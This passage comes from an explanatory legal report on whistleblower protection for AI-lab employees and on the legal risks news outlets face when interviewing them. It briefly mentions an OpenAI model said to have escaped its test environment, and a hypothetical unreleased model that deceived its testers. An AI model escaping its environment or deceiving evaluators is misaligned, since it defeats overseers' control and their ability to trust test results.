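The federal bill and SB 53 both protect reports to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them.

Neither protects a conversation with a colleague who has no power to act. Employees who want to compare contracts or complain together have to rely on older labour law, which protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces this law, considered severance agreements that barred eleven workers at a Michigan hospital from disparaging the hospital or revealing the agreements' terms. The board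 ruled that merely offering agreements with such broad restrictions was illegal.

This protection can cover talking to the press, since workers may take a labour dispute to the public. But a warning about a dangerous product is not necessarily part of a labour dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television company in Charlotte, North Carolina, dismiss technicians who had attacked its programmes in leaflets that didn't mention their contract dispute. An AI researcher who called a model unsafe without connecting this to working conditions could lose protection for the same reason.

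Labour law also excludes supervisors and managers. The board can order an employer to withdraw an illegal clause but can't impose a fine. A federal appeals court enforced the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on applying the ruling. New board members can overrule their predecessors, so *McLaren Macomb* protects workers less securely than a statute would.

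### Dangers that break no law

Many whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but an AI employee may be worried about something legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who saw the risk in advance and warned an official.

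SB 53 covers some dangers that break no law, but its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It includes only risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack directed by a person wouldn't count, however large. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently falls short, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. An employee would struggle to estimate such numbers for a danger that has never occurred.

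The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It would protect reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau and colleagues object that employees would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could cite almost any response as a defence. The objection to the wording is reasonable, but the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that such a failure occurred, so an employee who turned out to be mistaken could still be protected.

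### Journalists

Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill protects an interview with a reporter. Federal employees already have some protection for taking a concern directly to the public, so Gitau and colleagues are too sweeping when they call this unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal dismissed after telling a reporter that the government was removing marshals from certain flights. The law for federal employees protects "any disclosure" of a substantial and specific danger, with exceptions for classified information and disclosures that a statute forbids. The federal AI bill uses the same description of the danger but protects only reports to listed recipients.

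Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger. Their proposal would still exclude classified information.

The European Union already has similar conditions. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers former workers, contractors and volunteers as well as current staff. They may go public if they have reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They may also go public at once if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that an authority would probably not deal with the breach, or that they would face retaliation for reporting it.

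A person who meets these conditions is not liable for violating a secrecy agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach of law. No contract can waive that right. The directive covers only suspected breaches of law, but this limit matters less for AI in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Ignoring a danger may therefore be illegal. It is doubtful how far a researcher employed in California could rely on these rules.

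The British government announced new limits on nondisclosure agreements on 24 November 2026. From January, victims of crime will be able to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Employers will also be unable to use new agreements with workers to silence people who experience or witness harassment at work. The regulator of solicitors has restated its position on improper use of these agreements, according to *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026).

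None of this would help a Google DeepMind researcher worried about a dangerous model, because that doesn't involve harassment or, usually, a crime against the researcher. The Public Interest Disclosure Act, a British law passed in 1998, would help more. It protects workers who reveal information that they reasonably believe shows a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A contract is void so far as it prevents such a disclosure, and a worker dismissed for making one can claim compensation from an employment tribunal.

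The 1998 act allows disclosure to the press under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably, and not act for personal gain. Normally the worker must also have told the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Sofia Liguori's objection to Google's military contracts would be a poor fit for this law because she was mainly giving a moral opinion about facts that newspapers had already reported.

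### The employers' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to prefer that employees take concerns to an official. A safety test may reveal how to misuse or steal a model, and nobody can withdraw that information once it is published. An official can question the company and hear its side without making the information public. The California Legislature accepted part of this argument when it kept employees' reports out of public records, finding that they might contain information that could threaten public safety.

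Employers also have a commercial interest in keeping research from competitors. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes balancing useful disclosures against legitimate trade secrets as one of the main difficulties in writing these laws. These concerns justify restricting technical details much better than they justify a lifelong ban on criticism.

The argument for going to officials also assumes that they can act on what they hear. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these catastrophic risks. An employee could report a real danger through the approved route to an official who has no power to order a change.

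### What would have helped Wigand?

If a law like the federal AI bill had covered the tobacco industry, Wigand could have answered congressional staff in 1994 without waiting for a subpoena, and spoken to the Justice Department without a Brown and Williamson lawyer in the room. He could also have sought compensation if the company had punished him for doing so. The law would not have protected him for speaking to CBS.

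The 2016 trade-secret immunity would have been less useful even for Wigand's secret work with the Food and Drug Administration, because the agency was largely trying to find out whether it could regulate cigarettes rather than investigating a suspected violation. Labour law would have excluded him because he had been a vice-president. Rule 21F-17 would have covered only what he told the SEC.

The British act of 1998 would have given Wigand the best chance of protection for the CBS interview, had it existed and applied to his contract. His allegations concerned people's health, and by his account he had raised the danger of coumarin with Sandefur before the company fired him. Brown and Williamson would have cited CBS's consulting fee as evidence of personal gain, although CBS paid it for his work on an earlier story. He would also have had to persuade a tribunal that it was reasonable to tell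 millions of television viewers when the Food and Drug Administration was already listening to him.

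## Could a news outlet be sued for interviewing a former AI lab employee?

An AI company could sue, but it would probably lose if the outlet had only asked questions. It would have a better case if a reporter had gotten the source to reveal technical secrets, and its best case if the outlet had offered to cover the source's potential losses. The source usually risks much more than the outlet because of how AI companies have written their contracts.

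### How the contracts compare

| | Wigand, after November 1993 | OpenAI's exit papers, before May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | To reveal nothing he had learned as an employee | Never to criticise the company or mention the agreement, on top of existing confidentiality duties |
| What signing secured | The rest of two years' salary and health cover | Vested equity, often worth millions of dollars |
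| What the company could do about a breach | Stop the payments until March 1995, and after that only sue | Cancel the equity or block its sale |

A reporter takes less legal risk interviewing a source who promised not to criticise the company than one who promised to keep its secrets, because criticism alone doesn't reveal trade secrets.

Wigand needed his benefits immediately because his daughter required daily care. An AI researcher can usually find another well-paid job with insurance, so the pressure is less urgent, but it can last longer. Brown and Williamson had nothing left to withhold from Wigand after two years, whereas equity that an AI company can cancel stays at risk until the researcher manages to sell it.

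Not every AI contract works like OpenAI's, since neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind is known to have tied its clauses to vested equity.

### Who has to go to court?

A company that has to sue a former employee must pay lawyers, prove a breach and its losses, and perhaps hand over embarrassing documents, while the former employee keeps the money. If the company can cancel the former employee's equity itself, the former employee has to sue to get it back.

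Suppose a court would side with the company three times in ten, a lawsuit costs each side $300,000, and the company could prove $100,000 in losses from public criticism. A company that had to sue would spend $300,000 to win $30,000 on average, so it probably wouldn't bother. If it could instead cancel $2 million of the former employee's equity, the employee would have to spend $300,000 for a 70% chance of getting it back, and would end up $900,000 worse off on average. These figures are invented, but the difference doesn't depend much on them, because damages are limited to what the company can prove it lost, while the size of a clawback depends on how much equity the critic owns.

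A court might well refuse to allow such a clawback, but the former employee would have to sue to find out. Business Insider quotes a California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called the threat "egregious and unusual".

The outlet's legal defences don't help the source much either, because courts give less protection to people who have accepted a duty of secrecy. *A Journalist’s Guide to Reporting on Information Illegally Obtained*, by Clary, Griffin and other lawyers at the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes the case of a congressman who gave the media an illegally recorded phone call. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that he could not rely on *Bartnicki*, the ruling that had protected a radio host who broadcast such a recording, because he had a duty of confidentiality as a member of the House ethics committee. An outlet's lawyers could therefore approve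 an interview that still puts the source at legal risk.

### Does it matter if the clause is unenforceable?

Many of these clauses may be unenforceable. A former OpenAI employee could argue, for example, that the company gave nothing new in return for a lifelong ban on criticism, because the employee already owned the equity. An outlet would take a risk by relying too heavily on such arguments. Chasteen, reading the Restatement, notes that a defendant who knows about a contract can be liable even if he believes it isn't binding.

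The outlet's legal risk depends on why the clause fails. If the parties never formed a valid contract, the outlet can't have interfered with one. The Restatement also protects someone who uses proper means to stop people from carrying out an agreement that is illegal or violates an established public policy. But some defences, such as a claim that the company pressured or misled the person who signed, are available only to her. The contract may remain in force until she uses such a defence, and an outlet that persuades her to break it before then risks liability.

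Similar problems can remain after a company withdraws a clause. When OpenAI released former employees from their clauses in 2024, it kept the mutual ones and did not cancel anyone's duty to protect confidential information. An outlet could cite Google's assurance about former employees to show that Google had little interest in its clause, but the clause is still in the signed contracts.

### Hypothetical 1: a volunteer who reveals no secrets

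A former researcher writes to a reporter, unprompted, and says on the record that her old company releases its models too quickly. She doesn't describe any unpublished work. Her exit agreement forbids her from ever criticizing the company.

If the clause is valid, the former employee has broken her contract, but the company would struggle to prove the rest of its claim. The reporter accepted her offer and did not induce the breach. He also may not have known about the agreement. If it forbids her to mention it, she can't warn him without breaking that term too. Keeping agreements secret therefore makes it harder for a company to prove that reporters knew about them, although OpenAI's terms received so much publicity that a reporter who covers the company would have trouble claiming complete ignorance.

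The reporter's legal position would be somewhat weaker if he pressed her for a second interview. The California court in *Jenni Rivera* treated each new disclosure as a possible new breach, so he could have induced a breach by persuading her to give the second interview, even if she volunteered for the first.

Even then, the company would struggle to show that the reporter acted improperly. Of the seven factors in the Restatement, the most important here would be the reporter's motive, the public's interest in the subject and the company's interest in enforcing the contract. A company has a much weaker interest in suppressing an opinion than in protecting a design. Chasteen quotes a federal judge in New York who wrote in 1993 that courts were "increasingly reluctant" to enforce secrecy arrangements on matters of substantial public concern, which the judge distinguished from trade secrets.

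The company might claim that it lost customers, recruits or investors because of the interview. These losses would all come from damage to its reputation, so under *Hustler* and *Food Lion* it should not be able to recover them without proving a false statement made with actual malice. Trade secret law would not help the company, because the researcher revealed no secret.

The outlet could publish this interview with very little legal risk. The researcher could still lose her equity if her agreement allows the company to cancel it.

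### Hypothetical 2: a reluctant source and internal safety tests

A reporter knows that a former employee signed a confidentiality agreement. After weeks of calls, he persuades her to describe, from memory, internal tests in which an unreleased model deceived its testers.

This is close to what Bergman did with Wigand. The company could show that it had a contract with the employee, that the outlet knew about it, and that the outlet induced the employee to break it. The case would then depend on whether the outlet acted improperly and whether the company suffered a loss.

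New York would be a good place for the outlet to defend itself. In 2019 the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of a suit by Highland Capital, an investment adviser, against the publisher of the Wall Street Journal. A reporter had obtained information from employees who had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the court held that the alleged conduct was incidental to lawful newsgathering. When Justice Reed dismissed Donald Trump's $100 million claim against the New York Times in 2023, he noted that Trump had cited no case in which a court held a reporter liable for inducing a source to break a confidentiality provision.

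Trump's best precedent was *Lindberg v. Dow Jones* (2021), in which a federal judge let the plaintiff amend a similar claim because the facts might show that the publisher's conduct was not justified. The judge balanced the competing interests instead of applying the protection from the Highland case. An outlet would probably still win under that approach, but the case could take longer and cost more. The constitutional argument may not end a case early in other courts either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has refused to give reporters special immunity from general laws, including contract law, just because those laws might affect newsgathering.

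Whether the interference was improper could depend on the reporter's methods. Clary and colleagues advise that a journalist's legal risk depends largely on how actively he takes part in a source's illegal conduct. They describe a 2000 case in which a federal appeals court held that a television station could be liable because its reporter had advised a source on how to make illegal recordings. Breaking a contract is not a crime, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that telling a current employee which test records to copy is much riskier than asking a former employee what she remembers, which is ordinary reporting.

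The outlet's position would also be weaker if the former employee gave it company documents. Reed stressed that Mary Trump owned the files she gave to the Times. A safety report written at an AI company normally belongs to the company, so an outlet could not make the same argument about a copy that a researcher took with her.

The company could prove some losses that do not depend on its reputation. If the article printed the test questions, for example, developers might train models on the answers, and the company would have to pay for new tests. If it described an unusual training method, a competitor might copy it. An article saying only that the model deceived its testers would mostly harm the company's reputation.

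Trade secret law matters more here than in the first case. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it. The act counts inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy as an "improper means" of acquiring a secret. The company could therefore use the reporter's persuasion as part of a trade secret claim, without needing the seven-factor test. The act's immunity for whistleblowers covers confidential reports to officials and lawyers, but not interviews.

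The company would first have to show that the test results were a trade secret. Training methods and detailed test designs could easily qualify. A bad result is less likely to qualify, because the company may want to hide it mainly from customers and regulators. But the company could argue that competitors would also learn from the result which approaches to avoid.

The First Amendment might protect the article even if it contained a trade secret, but the Supreme Court left that question open in *Bartnicki*. Clary and colleagues cite a 2003 case about computer code for copying DVDs, in which California's highest court denied *Bartnicki*'s protection to trade secrets that were not a matter of public concern. A model that deceives its testers is plainly a matter of public concern, but the exact code used to test it might not be. The outlet would be safest if it reported what happened and left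 out technical details that readers don't need.

A company might also ask a judge to stop the article, but courts rarely allow such prior restraints. Loeb & Loeb's *Spolar v. Discovery Communications* (2020) describes a trade secret claim that the owners of a photograph brought against the broadcaster Discovery. The owners believed it was the last photograph of Abraham Lincoln and had spent nearly 25 years having experts examine it under nondisclosure agreements. The court found a prior restraint that violated Discovery's First Amendment rights, and held that the owners had not shown they were likely to win.

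### Hypothetical 3: a promise to replace $2 million of equity

The same source refuses to talk because her former company could cancel her equity. The outlet promises to pay her $2 million if the company cancels it, and she gives the interview.

The promise would provide most of the company's evidence. It would prove that the outlet knew about the agreement and expected her to break it. Because she had refused to speak without the promise, it would also make causation easy to show, as the payments did in *Jenni Rivera*.

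The outlet's conduct would count heavily against it in the argument over impropriety. Kovner, the media lawyer who thought journalists were free to ask Wigand questions, told Frontline, "You can't pay someone to break their obligation". He thought such a payment would be actionable, and called a contract to relieve a source of her obligations a "closer question". A promise to replace a former employee's lost equity falls between the two. She would not profit from it, but it would remove the main cost of breaking her agreement.

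The outlet could answer that the public urgently needed the information and that a company should not be able to silence critics by threatening to take property they have already earned. This is a serious First Amendment argument, especially if the story concerns a danger to many people. No known court decision settles whether it would succeed.

A payment made after the breach is easier to defend. In 2021 a federal appeals court considered a $5,000 payment by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, for documents that a source had taken three days earlier. According to Clary and colleagues, the court held that the payment did not remove First Amendment protection, since nothing suggested that the group had contacted the source before the theft. In this hypothetical, the outlet makes its promise before the breach in order to induce it.

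The promise helps the company prove that the outlet is liable more than it increases the damages. If the source only criticises the company, the company's losses are still almost entirely reputational. The company also can't collect twice for the same loss. Chasteen notes that damages paid by the person who broke the contract reduce what the other defendant owes, so the outlet could argue that the source's cancelled equity should count as a payment. But a jury that thought the outlet had bought the breach might award punitive damages.

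If the interview revealed a trade secret, the promise would also strengthen the company's trade secret claim. Federal law lists bribery among the improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and the company would try to describe the $2 million as a bribe. The outlet would reply that it had offered protection against a loss, not a reward.

Under this arrangement, the company could also make the outlet owe $2 million just by cancelling the equity. By contrast, Wigand's lawyer asked CBS to cover damages that Brown and Williamson would first have had to win in court. The source could not be sure of being paid, because courts may refuse to enforce a promise whose purpose is to bring about a civil wrong.

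### Have companies brought such claims against the press?

No AI company is publicly known to have sued or threatened to sue a news outlet for persuading an employee to break a secrecy or nondisparagement agreement. Such threats often stay private, so some may have gone unreported. Brown and Williamson also had not threatened CBS before Kaden stopped the Wigand interview.

Meta, which also develops AI, came closest to such a lawsuit when it asked an arbitrator for an order against the publishers of Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir. The arbitrator did not grant it. Meta is not known to have accused the publishers of tortious interference.

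Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a small group that monitors OpenAI. He told Fortune (2025) that an OpenAI subpoena had asked for "practically speaking, a list of every journalist" the group had spoken to about the company, along with congressional offices, former employees and others. This is Johnston's description of the subpoena, which was not a claim against any news outlet. But a former employee who had spoken to the group in confidence could reasonably worry about such a request.

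Apple's lawsuits show how a technology company might use trade secret law. In December 2004 it sued over leaks about its products, mainly to find the leakers, and tried to identify the confidential sources of three websites. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge rules state trade secret law trumps First Amendment* (2005) reported that a California judge allowed a subpoena to an internet provider because trade secret law had no exception for journalists. An appeals court later ruled that the journalists did not have to reveal their sources. The Reporters Committee noted that Apple had accused the reporters of taking trade secrets but had refused to name them as defendants.

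In July 2025 Apple sued the YouTuber Jon Prosser over videos that leaked details of its unreleased iPhone software. According to Slashdot's *Apple Sues YouTuber Jon Prosser Over iOS 26 Leaks*, Apple alleged that Prosser and another man had conspired to get into an Apple employee's development phone while the employee was away. In October, MacRumors' *iOS 26 Leaker Being Sued by Apple* (2025) reported that the court had entered a default against Prosser for not formally responding, though he said he had been in contact with Apple throughout. If Apple's account is right, Prosser helped obtain the secrets by intruding on someone's phone, which is very different from persuading a former employee to give an interview.

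## Have news organisations held back insiders' stories since, and do they hold back on AI?

American broadcasters have held back important stories since 1995, but fear of tortious interference clearly came up in only one of the best-known cases. In August 2017 NBC let the reporter Ronan Farrow take his investigation of the film producer Harvey Weinstein to another publication. Farrow says the network's top lawyer had warned him about tortious interference. NBC says the story wasn't ready.

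### NBC and Harvey Weinstein

Farrow began work on Weinstein in January 2017, when the NBC executive Noah Oppenheim suggested he look into posts by the actress Rose McGowan about being raped by an unnamed studio head. Over the next seven months, Farrow and his producer, Rich McHugh, spoke to several women who accused Weinstein of harassment or assault. They also obtained part of a police recording in which Weinstein appeared to admit groping a model, Ambra Gutierrez. Weinstein had paid many of his accusers to keep quiet.

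According to The New York Review of Books, Farrow's book *Catch and Kill* describes a meeting that August with Kim Harris, general counsel of NBCUniversal. He says Harris said the network might be "open to a tortious interference argument" because several of his sources, including McGowan and Gutierrez, had apparently broken confidentiality agreements by talking to him. McHugh wrote in Vanity Fair that the network had raised this concern. But he may have heard about the warning from Farrow, because NBC lists only Farrow and Rich Greenberg, the head of its investigative unit, as meeting the general counsels on 2 August.

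NBC News sent its staff a long account of the affair in September 2018, which describes the meeting of 2 August as "general guidance" on possible legal challenges. Oppenheim, by then president of NBC News, sent another rebuttal in October 2019, which Adweek published in full. Neither document mentions tortious interference, even to deny that Harris raised it. She probably did raise it, since any competent lawyer would have considered the risk, but that doesn't mean she told anyone to drop the story.

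The risk was also smaller than it looked. McGowan later found that her agreement did not require confidentiality. Gutierrez's settlement did, but to enforce it Weinstein would have had to ask a court to protect a contract that concealed an alleged sexual assault. Brown and Williamson could at least have claimed that Wigand's interview revealed commercial secrets.

NBC's stated reason was that no victim or witness would go on the record. McGowan had declined to name Weinstein on camera, and on 2 August her lawyer withdrew permission to use the interview. NBC then asked three of its experienced journalists to review Farrow's material, and all three thought it was not ready to broadcast.

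Farrow and McHugh dispute this. McHugh says that McGowan had named Weinstein to them off camera and agreed to do so on camera, but cancelled because she sensed that NBC was stalling. Emily Nestor, who had worked for Weinstein as a temp, said she had tentatively offered to use her name. In a statement Adweek published in 2018, NBC answered that one of its producers had spoken to Nestor in mid-August and that Nestor had never said she was willing. McHugh also says the lawyers vetted and cleared the reporting, while NBC says they gave advice but never approved the script.

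Even if NBC's explanation is true, the secrecy agreements probably did much to block the story. Oppenheim wrote that Gutierrez declined an interview because, according to Farrow, her settlement still bound her. The settlement also included a sworn statement that the acts Weinstein seemed to admit on the recording had never happened. Ken Auletta of The New Yorker learned of payments and nondisclosure agreements in 2002, but no accuser would let him use her name, and the magazine left the allegations out. Weinstein's contracts could therefore deprive reporters of the named sources their editors required, which could keep a story off the air without anyone threatening a broadcaster.

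It is harder to explain why NBC stopped looking for those sources. On 17 August it agreed to let Farrow take his work elsewhere. McHugh says Greenberg told him the next day, "You are to stand down." NBC replies that Farrow had already left by then. But Farrow and McHugh say executives had been telling them to pause their reporting well before that. The New York Review points out that if the executives had worried only about quality, they should have encouraged more reporting. Kaden's order in 1995 drew a similar objection, because it also prevented journalists from strengthening the story.

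Farrow's article appeared in The New Yorker on 10 October, five days after the New York Times broke the story, and named eight accusers. According to NBC, seven of them had not been in his reporting for the network, and the eighth had never given NBC permission to use her name. This supports NBC's claim that the story needed more work, but it also shows that a willing publication could finish that work in less than eight weeks.

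Farrow has suggested that Weinstein silenced NBC by threatening to expose sexual misconduct by Matt Lauer, its best-known presenter. NBC denies it, and the New York Review found that Farrow's sources had only heard about the threat second-hand. The evidence that NBC held back for fear of a tortious interference claim is also weak. Kaden told CBS journalists that such a claim was the reason for withholding the Wigand interview, but even on Farrow's account, Harris only mentioned it as a danger.

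### CBS and Stormy Daniels

Seven months after Farrow left NBC, *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Stormy Daniels, an adult-film actress whose real name is Stephanie Clifford. She said she had sex with Donald Trump in 2006, which he denied. Eleven days before the 2016 election, she had plainly promised not to give such an interview, signing a nondisclosure agreement in return for $130,000 from Trump's lawyer, Michael Cohen.

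According to CBS News' programme transcript, *Stormy Daniels describes her alleged affair with Donald Trump* (2018), Trump's lawyers said Daniels would owe $1 million for each breach. They had already claimed more than $20 million. Cohen had also obtained an arbitrator's order to keep her quiet, and Meta later obtained a similar order against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

Anderson Cooper recorded the interview with Stormy Daniels on 8 March 2018. Two days later, BuzzFeed News' *Trump Lawyers Are Considering A Challenge To Stop "60 Minutes" From Airing* reported that lawyers associated with Trump were preparing to ask a court to stop the broadcast. CBS had received no legal threat by the following evening, according to The Week's *Stormy Daniels taped a 60 Minutes interview*. The Associated Press reported that David Rhodes, the president of CBS News, said he couldn't imagine what the basis for an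 injunction would be. He said his staff still had to check documents and what Daniels's lawyers had told them. CBS aired the interview on 25 March.

Rhodes's point about an injunction was sound, because American courts strongly disfavour prior restraints and CBS had not signed the agreement. But Kaden had feared damages, and in theory Trump could have sought those from CBS too.

He would have had a weaker case than Brown and Williamson. Two days before the interview, Daniels had sued to cancel her agreement and attached a copy of it to her complaint, so she had evidently decided to fight it in public. CBS could have said it merely accepted her offer to talk. It also seems not to have paid her, since she joked to Cooper that he hadn't even bought her breakfast. The interview was about a president's conduct and contained no trade secrets.

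The story was also no longer secret. The Wall Street Journal had revealed the payment in January, and a magazine had since published an old interview in which Daniels described the affair. CBS's position was therefore more like the one it was in in February 1996, after the Journal had published Wigand's testimony, than the one it was in in October 1995. A known secrecy agreement and a rumoured lawsuit did not stop CBS in 2018, but the broadcast doesn't show what CBS would have done if nobody else had reported the story.

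The old interview had also been withheld. In 2011 Daniels agreed to tell her story to a sister publication of the celebrity magazine In Touch for $15,000. Former employees said that Cohen threatened to sue after the magazine asked Trump for comment, and it dropped the story. Daniels had not yet signed the 2016 agreement, so a legal threat could stop publication even without a secrecy contract.

### CBS under new owners

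In October 2024, Trump sued CBS over a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in that year's presidential election. He alleged that the programme had edited an answer to make her sound better, and demanded $10 billion, which he later raised to $20 billion. CBS said the editing was routine. Its parent company, Paramount, needed federal approval for a merger with Skydance, the film company run by David Ellison.

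Bill Owens, the executive producer of *60 Minutes*, resigned in April 2025, telling staff he could no longer make independent decisions about the programme. The head of CBS News left the next month. Michigan Public (2025) notes that both resigned while the network was exploring a settlement with Trump. Paramount agreed in July to pay $16 million, without an apology, and said the settlement had nothing to do with the merger. Federal regulators approved the merger later that month.

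This looks a lot like 1995, when CBS also faced the prospect of an enormous claim during a sale. But CBS had already broadcast the Harris interview, and nobody had broken a contract to give it. Officials Trump had appointed could also delay or block the merger even if his lawsuit was weak, a power Brown and Williamson lacked.

Ellison then appointed Bari Weiss, founder of the opinion website The Free Press, as editor-in-chief of CBS News. On 21 December 2025 she removed a report by the correspondent Sharyn Alfonsi from that night's *60 Minutes*. The report covered Venezuelan migrants who described torture at CECOT, a prison in El Salvador where the Trump administration had sent them.

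Alfonsi told colleagues the decision was political. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Weiss told the staff that other outlets had already done similar work and that CBS needed to get "the principals on the record and on camera". CBS's lawyers had already vetted the report and the network had promoted it, according to TheWrap's *CBS Finally Airs Shelved ‘60 Minutes’ ‘Inside CECOT’ Report* (2026).

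CBS broadcast the report four weeks later, on 18 January. Viewers could check what had changed because a Canadian network had posted the original online by mistake. Bauder (2026), in *CBS airs '60 Minutes' report on Trump deportations that was suddenly pulled*, found that the body of the report was the same. The new version had an updated introduction and ended with statements from the administration. It still had no interview with an official, which Weiss had publicly said the report needed.

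Weiss had some basis for her other complaint, that the report did not reflect the administration's view well enough. Some of the statements CBS added were dated before 21 December, and Alfonsi's first version had not used them. But CBS hardly needed four weeks to add a few written statements.

Alfonsi and several colleagues have since left. CBS News (2026) reported in June that it had fired the correspondent Scott Pelley a day after a confrontation with the programme's new executive producer, Nick Bilton. *We Watched ‘60 Minutes’ so You Don’t Have To* (Blake, 2026), a commentary hostile to Weiss, counts Alfonsi among the correspondents Weiss forced out. Wallace kept his job after criticising management on television in 1995, so dissent seems to have become riskier for the programme's journalists.

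The prison report is poor evidence of how CBS would treat a source bound by a secrecy agreement, because neither side in the dispute mentioned one. It does show that clearing a story with the lawyers no longer guarantees that *60 Minutes* will broadcast it on time.

### Do media companies' ties to AI make them cautious?

Many news publishers now earn money from AI companies. In a typical licensing deal, the publisher lets the company use its articles to train AI models or answer users' questions. OpenAI has signed such deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, The Washington Post and Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider. News Corp's May 2024 deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns.

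Vox Media announced a deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, a week after Vox published Kelsey Piper's second story about the company's exit agreements. The journalists' union complained that management had given them no warning. Such deals usually take more than a week to negotiate, so Vox Media was probably already talking to OpenAI when Vox published both of Piper's stories, which is mildly reassuring. Vox also covered the "Right to Warn" letter in June, after the deal, and disclosed the partnership in its articles on OpenAI.

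Business Insider is a better test because its owner, Axel Springer, had signed a deal with OpenAI in December 2023. Five months later, Business Insider reported critically on OpenAI's threat to cancel former employees' equity. But Vox had already broken the story, so Business Insider risked less than if it had published first.

Commercial interests can also favour publishing insiders' criticism. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI for copyright infringement since December 2023, and has interviewed several of the company's internal critics. It had good journalistic reasons for those interviews, but its coverage cannot show how a newspaper behaves when criticism threatens its own income.

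An owner's other businesses may matter more than a licence. David Ellison's father, Larry, co-founded Oracle and helped to finance the purchase of Paramount. In 2025 Oracle agreed to supply OpenAI with computing power in a contract reportedly worth about $300 billion. If a former OpenAI employee told *60 Minutes* something that frightened OpenAI's investors or customers, the story could hurt Oracle, the Ellison family's largest asset. As with the Tisch family and Lorillard in 1995, there is a conflict of interest, but no direct evidence that the Ellisons have used their position to suppress an insider's story.

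Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns The Washington Post, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The Post has reported extensively on AI insiders. In July 2024 it reported OpenAI employees' claims that the company had rushed safety tests of a new model, and in November 2026 it covered the dispute over Google DeepMind's contracts. But OpenAI and Google both compete with Anthropic, so neither story shows whether the Post would publish an insider's damaging account of a company in which Amazon had invested.

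### What AI insiders have been able to say on air

*60 Minutes* has given critics of technology companies a lot of airtime. In October 2021 Pelley interviewed Frances Haugen, who had copied thousands of pages of internal research before leaving Facebook. Legally, she was at least as risky a source as Wigand, because she had presumably signed the company's usual confidentiality terms and had also taken documents, which his interview did not require.

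In October 2023 Pelley interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google that spring to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Hinton mostly gave his opinion and revealed no company secrets, so CBS faced little legal risk.

In November 2025, after the Skydance merger, *60 Minutes* interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned of serious dangers from AI. This is weak evidence that the new owners tolerate insiders' criticism, because Amodei was speaking for his company, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, a customer of Oracle.

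The most daring *60 Minutes* interviews also followed reports in The Wall Street Journal, which had already published Wigand's testimony, the payment to Daniels and many of Haugen's documents. These broadcasts therefore don't show whether CBS would be the first to publish secrets that an AI researcher disclosed in breach of a contract.

No news organisation is publicly known to have withheld an AI insider's account because of a secrecy agreement, a licensing deal or an owner's investments. Reporters have published a good deal that AI companies wanted to keep private, including OpenAI's exit documents and employees' complaints about its testing. If editors were routinely refusing such stories, some reporters would probably have said so by now.

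However, a few withheld stories could easily have stayed hidden. The public learned about the Wigand interview because Bergman leaked to the New York Times that CBS had decided not to air it. Farrow could describe what happened at NBC because another publication had printed his work. It took seven years, and Daniels becoming famous, before former employees of In Touch revealed that the magazine had held back her story. In each case, someone had to be willing to embarrass an employer or former employer.

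The lack of a known case is better evidence against news organisations widely withholding AI insiders' accounts than against a handful of such decisions. If each withheld story had an independent one-in-five chance of eventually becoming public, there would be a 51% chance that none of three withheld accounts had come out, but only about a 1% chance that none of twenty had. The one-in-five figure is invented to illustrate this, and recent decisions have had less time to leak.

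News organisations can also be cautious in ways that nobody would recognise as withholding a story. A lawyer may remove one paragraph about a test result, or a reporter may not call a researcher who has signed a strict agreement. An editor may ask for a second named source, knowing that everyone else who saw the test has signed the same contract. A source whose agreement is secret can't easily say in public that a newspaper turned her down. If she takes her account to another outlet or posts it online, readers will see the story without learning that anyone refused it.
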